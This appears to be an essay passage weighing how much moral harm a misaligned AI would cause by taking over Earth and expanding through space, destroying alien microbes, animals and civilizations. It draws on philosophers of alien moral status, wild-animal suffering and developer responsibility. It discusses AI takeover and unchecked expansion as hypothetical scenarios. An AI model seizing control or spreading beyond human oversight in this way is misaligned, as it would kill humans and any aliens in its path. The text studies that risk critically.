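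Humans do have one advantage over many possible AIs in that their wants are easier to satisfy. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. The two options would be equally good to an AI that valued every galaxy equally. People who already had billions of stars might give up a tenth of them for a fairly weak reason, such as curiosity or a feeling that living planets should be left alone. This matters most for microbes, because protecting the entire star systems they live in could mean giving up a lot of resources, and the moral reasons for doing so are the most disputed.

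Human-guided expansion could also go wrong if humans spread as thousands of independent groups, as Torres expects, because some of them would probably ignore any rule about alien life. A rule built into the first probes would be more reliable, because the probes would go through so few rounds of copying. But the people who launched those probes would then be deciding for everyone, and an aligned AI would carry out their decision even if it was careless.

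Suppose the territory has 100 billion worlds with microbes and 1,000 with civilizations, and a misaligned AI would ruin them all. If humans would spare 95% of the civilizations and 20% of the microbial worlds, misalignment accounts for the loss of 950 civilizations and 20 billion microbial worlds. If humans decided that microbes deserved no protection, misalignment would still account for the loss of 950 civilizations but no microbial worlds.

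## How much harm to alien life matters morally

If one habitable planet in 1,000 has microbes, an AI expanding from Earth would reach between 1 billion and 300 billion microbial worlds, based on the range of territory sizes that Hanson and colleagues estimate. Someone who values a whole world of microbes as much as one human life would count the loss of these microbes as at least a billion deaths, while someone who gives microbes no value would count only the loss of what might have evolved from them.

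### Microbes and plant-like life

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that destroying simple life on another world would make the universe worse, though he notes in *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes* (2022) that almost nobody feels guilty about killing bacteria with an antibiotic. He compares a universe containing only a sterile planet with one containing only a planet with simple life. He thinks the one with life is better, even though nobody is there to enjoy it.

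A commenter disagrees, arguing that things can only be valuable to or for someone. If the thought experiment rules out any chance that the life will ever become conscious or meet anything conscious, the commenter sees no difference in value between the two planets. Schwitzgebel replies that value depends on what well-informed, intelligent and social beings would agree on after long reflection, and he expects them to value complex systems for their own sake. That expectation is a guess, and he admits he isn't sure how to argue for his view beyond inviting people to reflect on it.

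The microbiologist Charles Cockell argues in *The value of microorganisms* that microbes have intrinsic value because of their conation, which is roughly a striving toward ends such as staying alive. The philosopher Erik Persson doubts that this is enough. In *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life* (2012), he argues that a thing can move or grow in some direction without the result mattering to it. He also objects that people can't eat, wash their hands or treat an infection without killing living things, and that a principle nobody can follow isn't an ethical principle. Cockell accepts in *Planetary protection* that his ethic can only be theoretical for individual microbes.

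The practical objection is much weaker for whole biospheres, since everyday acts such as handwashing kill individual microbes, not biospheres. Ecocentrism, the view that species and ecosystems have moral status of their own, avoids the objection entirely. But Persson finds it difficult to see how anything could matter to a species or an ecosystem.

In *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, Peters (2018) rejects attempts to derive what is good from how nature works. He argues instead that life is valuable because only living things can experience and appreciate what is good, and he concludes that living creatures have intrinsic value everywhere in the universe. This argument applies better to animals than to microbes, which probably experience nothing.

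Persson thinks microbes could deserve protection without having moral status. He gives the example of a vase that has been in a family for generations, which the owner values for itself and not for any use, though nobody thinks the vase has interests. People could value alien microbes in the same way, and others would then have a reason to protect the microbes out of respect for those people. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life*, a 2025 article on synthetic biology, instead grants microbes an objective value of their own but denies that this obliges humans to care for them.

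Persson's account works well for a mission to Mars, but less well for a misaligned AI that has already killed everyone who valued the microbes. People alive today can still want life on distant worlds to outlive them, just as they can want a forest to. It is unclear how much weight such a wish should have when it concerns billions of worlds nobody will ever have heard of.

#### Whether a billion worlds matter more than one

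Carl Sagan wrote that if Mars has life, the planet belongs to the Martians, even if they are only microbes. Lupisella (2005), in *The Value of Martian Microbes*, describes views ranging from those that protect only rational creatures to "cosmocentric" ones, which treat value as belonging to the universe as a whole. He suggests that life with an independent origin might be valuable because it adds to the diversity of the cosmos.

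If diversity is what matters, the value of microbial worlds may not grow in proportion to their number. One of Schwitzgebel's commenters thinks people would treasure the first alien microbes they found, but would not care much about the thousandth planet covered in them. The commenter says rarity would also explain why killing a few microbes as samples seems fine while killing all of them does not. Schwitzgebel thinks rarity is only part of the explanation.

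Suppose each doubling of the number of microbial worlds adds as much value as the first world did. A billion worlds would then be worth only about 31 times as much as one, so someone who valued the first world at one human life would value them all at about 31 lives. But ruining every world in its territory would also destroy whatever variety they had, so on this view, an AI would have a strong reason to keep a sample of them and a weak reason to keep the rest.

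Plant-like alien life, such as a forest, might be more complex or beautiful than microbes, which matters to people who value complexity. But if it feels nothing, on Persson's view it has no more moral status than they do. Another commenter warns that alien microbes might have properties that microbes on Earth lack. Persson also recommends caution, because people might not recognize sentience in something very unlike an animal.

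The case for giving moral status to life that feels nothing looks weak, whatever its size.

Whether microbes matter because of what they might evolve into is a separate question. People who debate directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of lifeless planets with microbes, disagree about whether starting a biosphere is good. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* distinguishes biocentrists, who think a universe with life is objectively better than one without, from welfarists, who care only about how living beings feel. A biocentrist who thinks humans ought to seed planets should regard an AI that prevents life from arising as a disaster. A welfarist's view should depend on whether the animals that eventually evolved would have good lives.

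### Animals

Persson thinks the best criterion for moral status is sentience, the ability to experience things as good or bad. By that criterion, an alien animal that can suffer counts in the same way as a dog or a salmon. It would then seem far worse for an AI to kill a planet of animals than a planet of microbes. But some philosophers and researchers think most wild animals have lives so bad that ending a biosphere might be neutral or even good.

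The main argument that suffering outweighs happiness in nature concerns reproduction. Many species have very large numbers of young and give each one little care, a strategy biologists call r-selection. If a fish lays a million eggs in its lifetime and the population is stable, on average about two of the young survive to replace their parents. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, argues that because most animals starve or are eaten soon after they come into existence, their suffering vastly outweighs their happiness. Tomasik (2015), in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, more cautiously calls it plausible that suffering dominates. If natural selection works the same way elsewhere, suffering could also outweigh happiness among alien animals.

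The argument depends on how many of the young can feel anything when they die, and how intense the feeling is. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng concluded from a mathematical model of evolution that suffering exceeds enjoyment, but he and Zach Groff later found an error in the model. The corrected version doesn't show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates, as Groff writes in *How much do wild animals suffer*.

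A simplified example shows why a high death rate doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an animal succeeds with probability *p* and feels enjoyment *E*, or fails and feels suffering *S*. To motivate it, evolution needs a fixed gap between the two feelings, but intense feelings use up energy. If the cost of a feeling rises with the square of its intensity, the cheapest arrangement satisfies:

*p* × *E* = (1 − *p*) × *S*

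If the resources a feeling uses rise with the square of its intensity, total enjoyment equals total suffering even if 99% of animals fail, because evolution makes the common feeling mild and the rare one intense. If they rise with the cube of intensity, the same failure rate gives about ten times as much suffering as enjoyment. If they rise with the power of 1.5, it gives 99 times as much enjoyment as suffering. Nobody knows what resources feelings actually use in animals on Earth, let alone in alien ones.

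The Conversation's *What is life like as a wild animal* argues that wild animals' lives are probably a lot better than many researchers think. It criticizes the pessimists for focusing on how animals die and paying too little attention to the rest of their experience. The argument is weakest for animals that live only a few days, because dying takes up a larger part of their lives.

Even if suffering outweighs happiness among the animals, killing them may still wrong them. Horta (2015) argues that animals have an interest in not dying as well as in not suffering. He wants humans to reduce the harm in nature, and early death is a large part of that harm.

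#### Cosmic rescue missions

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, and coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for extending this to other planets. *Objections*, a page on his website HedWeb, suggests using self-copying probes, the same technology that would carry a misaligned AI. It argues that alien animals would probably have evolved pain and pleasure, because these are an efficient way to guide behaviour.

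Pearce (2025), in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, says that only AI could carry out such missions, because he considers human space travel unrealistic. AI probes could either "retire" a biosphere by ending it or "reprogram" it so that its animals no longer suffer. He calls retirement politically unacceptable. He also believes that digital computers can't be conscious, which raises the problem of how they could tell which aliens are conscious.

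In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) doubts that humans would send rescue missions for alien life. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people might not want to spend the energy unless they planned to mine the planets. Humans might also spread wild animals to new worlds. He gives about a 70% chance that space colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevented.

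Suppose a biosphere is worth −1 if everyone leaves it alone, 0 if something ends it, and +1 if humans reprogram it. If humans would reprogram a share *q* of the biospheres they reached and leave the rest alone, the average value is:

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

This is above zero only if humans would reprogram more than half. Someone who accepts these values and shares Tomasik's doubts must therefore conclude that the animals would be better off if the AI reached them.

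But a misaligned AI would not be acting for the animals' sake, so it would have no reason to kill them painlessly, and it might keep some for experiments. Tomasik expects a generally intelligent AI to do science, to use large numbers of possibly sentient robots, and perhaps to run programs with processes similar enough to pain to count as suffering. He thinks some such AIs would cause more suffering than an AI friendly to humans, and others would cause less.

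The AI would also have far more energy than the biosphere it replaced. A planet like Earth receives about one part in two billion of its star's light. If an AI captured all of that star's light, and its computations involved a two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the biosphere did, it would cause as much suffering as it ended. It would also use many stars that had no animals near them. So pessimism about wild animals' lives weakens the claim that destroying a biosphere is bad, but is a poor reason to welcome a misaligned AI.

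### Persons

Alien people would be able to reason, plan and care about one another, whatever their bodies were like. According to Persson, people who limit moral status to humans usually justify this by pointing to something that, on Earth, only humans have, such as language or rationality. If aliens have it too, these people must either accept that aliens have moral status or look for a new criterion that excludes them.

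Ranking the moral importance of persons by intelligence would be risky for humans, since aliens might be more intelligent. It would also favour the misaligned AI over all its victims.

Distance is also a poor reason to give harm to aliens less weight. A painful death is just as bad for someone a billion light years away, even though distance limits what people can know about aliens and do for them. Baum and colleagues contrast universalist ethics with an ethic that values only what belongs to one's own civilization, which they describe as selfishness on a larger scale.

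Partial views hold that people may, or should, give extra weight to those they have a special relationship with. Parents may save their own child before a stranger's, and humans might likewise put humanity first. Views that base morality on cooperation, or on belonging to the same biological community, could exclude aliens completely. Persson mentions land ethics, a version of ecocentrism on which alien life has no moral status because it has no kinship with life on Earth.

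If aliens didn't matter morally because humans can't cooperate with them, neither would a tribe humans had never met or people who will live 500 years from now, yet it would be wrong to bury a bomb that would kill them. Ordinary partiality towards those close to us is a more plausible reason to give aliens less weight, but it mainly concerns whom to help. A father may buy medicine for his daughter instead of a stranger, but he may not poison the stranger's well for her benefit. Partiality therefore gives humans a good excuse for not sending rescue missions to aliens, but a much weaker one for releasing an AI that kills them.

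### How moral theories change the size of the harm

Suppose an AI takes over Earth and then claims 10 trillion stars, the low end of Hanson and colleagues' range. If 1,000 quiet civilizations arise for every expanding one, and each lasts a million years, then on average about 0.4 quiet civilizations will be alive when the AI reaches them. If each has ten billion people and the AI kills them all, it will kill about four billion aliens on average.

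Suppose also that 10,000 planets in the territory have a trillion sentient animals each, and that an animal's death counts a millionth as much as a person's. If the animals' lives are worth living, their deaths together count as much as the deaths of ten billion people. Finally, suppose humans would have had a 1% chance of filling the territory with ten billion people around each star.

| Who loses | Loss on the total view, in people | Loss on a person-affecting view, in people |
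|---|---|---|
| Humans alive now | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Alien people alive when the AI arrives | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Alien animals alive when the AI arrives | 10 billion, or a gain if their lives are bad | 10 billion, or a gain if their lives are bad |
| People who might have lived among the stars | 10²¹ | 0 |

On the total view, the aliens' deaths matter about four trillionths as much as the loss of possible future people. On a person-affecting view, those future people don't count, because someone who never exists can't be worse off. But an alien born 50 million years from now can be worse off, if the AI's probes arrive 30 years after its birth and cut its life short.

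Leaving animals aside, the four billion alien deaths are then a third of the total loss, and the largest part of it after the deaths of people alive now. If quiet civilizations last ten million years instead of one million, the AI kills 40 billion aliens on average, five times as many as the people it kills on Earth. The four billion is also an average. With 0.4 civilizations expected in the AI's path, there is about a two-in-three chance that none is alive there. If only half of takeovers lead to expansion, the average falls to two billion.

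A person-affecting view makes the harms of prevention and displacement much smaller. Preventing life from arising harms nobody who will exist anyway, and displacement mostly prevents the birth of aliens who would have lived in the galaxies the AI took. The view therefore makes destruction far more important by comparison and removes most of the reason to worry about how aliens would have used the space.

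#### Whether the same aliens would exist

The calculation assumes that human actions don't affect which aliens are born, which may be false. Light from an AI's activities reaches an alien planet before the probes do. Even a slight disturbance can eventually change the weather there, and therefore who meets whom and which children they have. After enough time, the planet would be full of people who would never have existed if humans had not built the AI.

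If some aliens would not have been born without the AI, and they have good lives until its probes arrive, then building the AI was not worse for them. On a strict person-affecting view, building it therefore wronged none of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

The problem would affect almost everyone in the AI's path. Probes traveling at 99% of light speed would arrive less than 40 years after the light from their launch only on planets within about 4,000 light years. At half of light speed, the limit is 40 light years. Beyond these distances, a growing share of the population would have been born after the light arrived.

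Few people would accept the strict conclusion in ordinary cases. Suppose a company buries toxic waste that kills a town's residents 200 years later, and the digging also changes which people are born there. The residents still seem to have a serious complaint. One explanation is that we should compare how well people fare in each outcome, even when they are different people, as long as some would exist either way. The alien deaths then count in full. Another explanation is that killing people harms them, so the probes would harm the aliens even if the earlier decision to build the AI did not make their lives worse overall.

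### Whether causing the harm matters in itself

Sterilizing an inhabited planet would kill its people, whether the cause was a natural explosion or an AI. According to *The Idea of Precaution*, a paper on regulating biotechnology, damage is the same whether humans or natural forces cause it. For people who judge actions only by their results, the cause makes no moral difference. Many others think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the results are the same.

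The difference between causing harm and failing to help matters most for people who don't feel obliged to help aliens. They can think humans have no duty to warn or rescue a distant civilization but do have a strong duty not to build something that destroys it. HedWeb's page objects that "inaction can be culpable too" and compares alien animals to a drowning toddler. Walking past a drowning child is very wrong, but most people would judge pushing the child in more harshly.

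Causing harm also weakens the excuse that someone else would have done it later. If an AI from Earth ruins a microbial world that another expanding civilization would have ruined a billion years later, someone who looks only at results counts the loss of those billion years, but someone who thinks causing harm is wrong in itself will say the AI is not excused, just as a killer is not excused because someone else would have killed the victim later. This distinction matters less for the other harms, because preventing life from starting on an empty planet wrongs no one, and taking unclaimed galaxies does not clearly injure aliens who have never been there.

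#### Responsibility for what an AI does

The AI, not humans, would kill the aliens, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after the last human had died. When one person freely commits a crime, others are usually less responsible for it, and parents are not to blame for everything their adult children do.

The developers of a misaligned AI would have chosen to make it, shaped its goals through training, and released it or failed to contain it, so the parents of an adult child are a poor comparison. Developers who had heard the warnings could not claim that the danger was unforeseeable. They would be more like someone who breeds a dangerous animal behind a weak fence. Even if the AI were a moral agent and deserved some of the blame, its developers would still be to blame, just as someone who hires a willing assassin is still guilty.

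Responsibility would also vary among humans. Developers who raced ahead would bear more than governments that failed to stop them, and most people would bear almost none. Each developer might argue that withdrawing would have saved few aliens, because a rival would have built the same AI a few months later. Even if that were true, it wouldn't excuse the developers as a group, since they could have prevented the harm by agreeing to stop.

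#### Risk without consent

People impose small risks on each other all the time, for instance by driving. This seems acceptable partly because nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel, and because those who object can try to change the rules. Aliens would get nothing from an AI built on Earth, and they can't object to a project they don't know about. A civilization that was building a dangerous AI of its own would have less reason to complain, but most quiet civilizations might not be building one.

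Requiring consent for every risk would forbid almost everything, since almost any action has some tiny chance of killing someone. The size of the risk therefore matters. With a 10% chance of takeover, a 50% chance that the AI then expands, and a one-in-three chance that a quiet civilization is alive in its path, the chance of destroying at least one such civilization is about one in 60. If humanity is typical, the assumed ratio gives it only a one-in-1,000 chance of producing an expanding civilization, and the risk falls to about one in 3,000.

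These figures already account for the chance that the aliens do not exist, so that chance is not a further excuse. A hunter who fires into a forest that is probably empty still risks the lives of anyone in it. A one-in-3,000 chance of killing ten billion people who had no say and nothing to gain would be hard to justify to them, even for a project that could greatly benefit humans.
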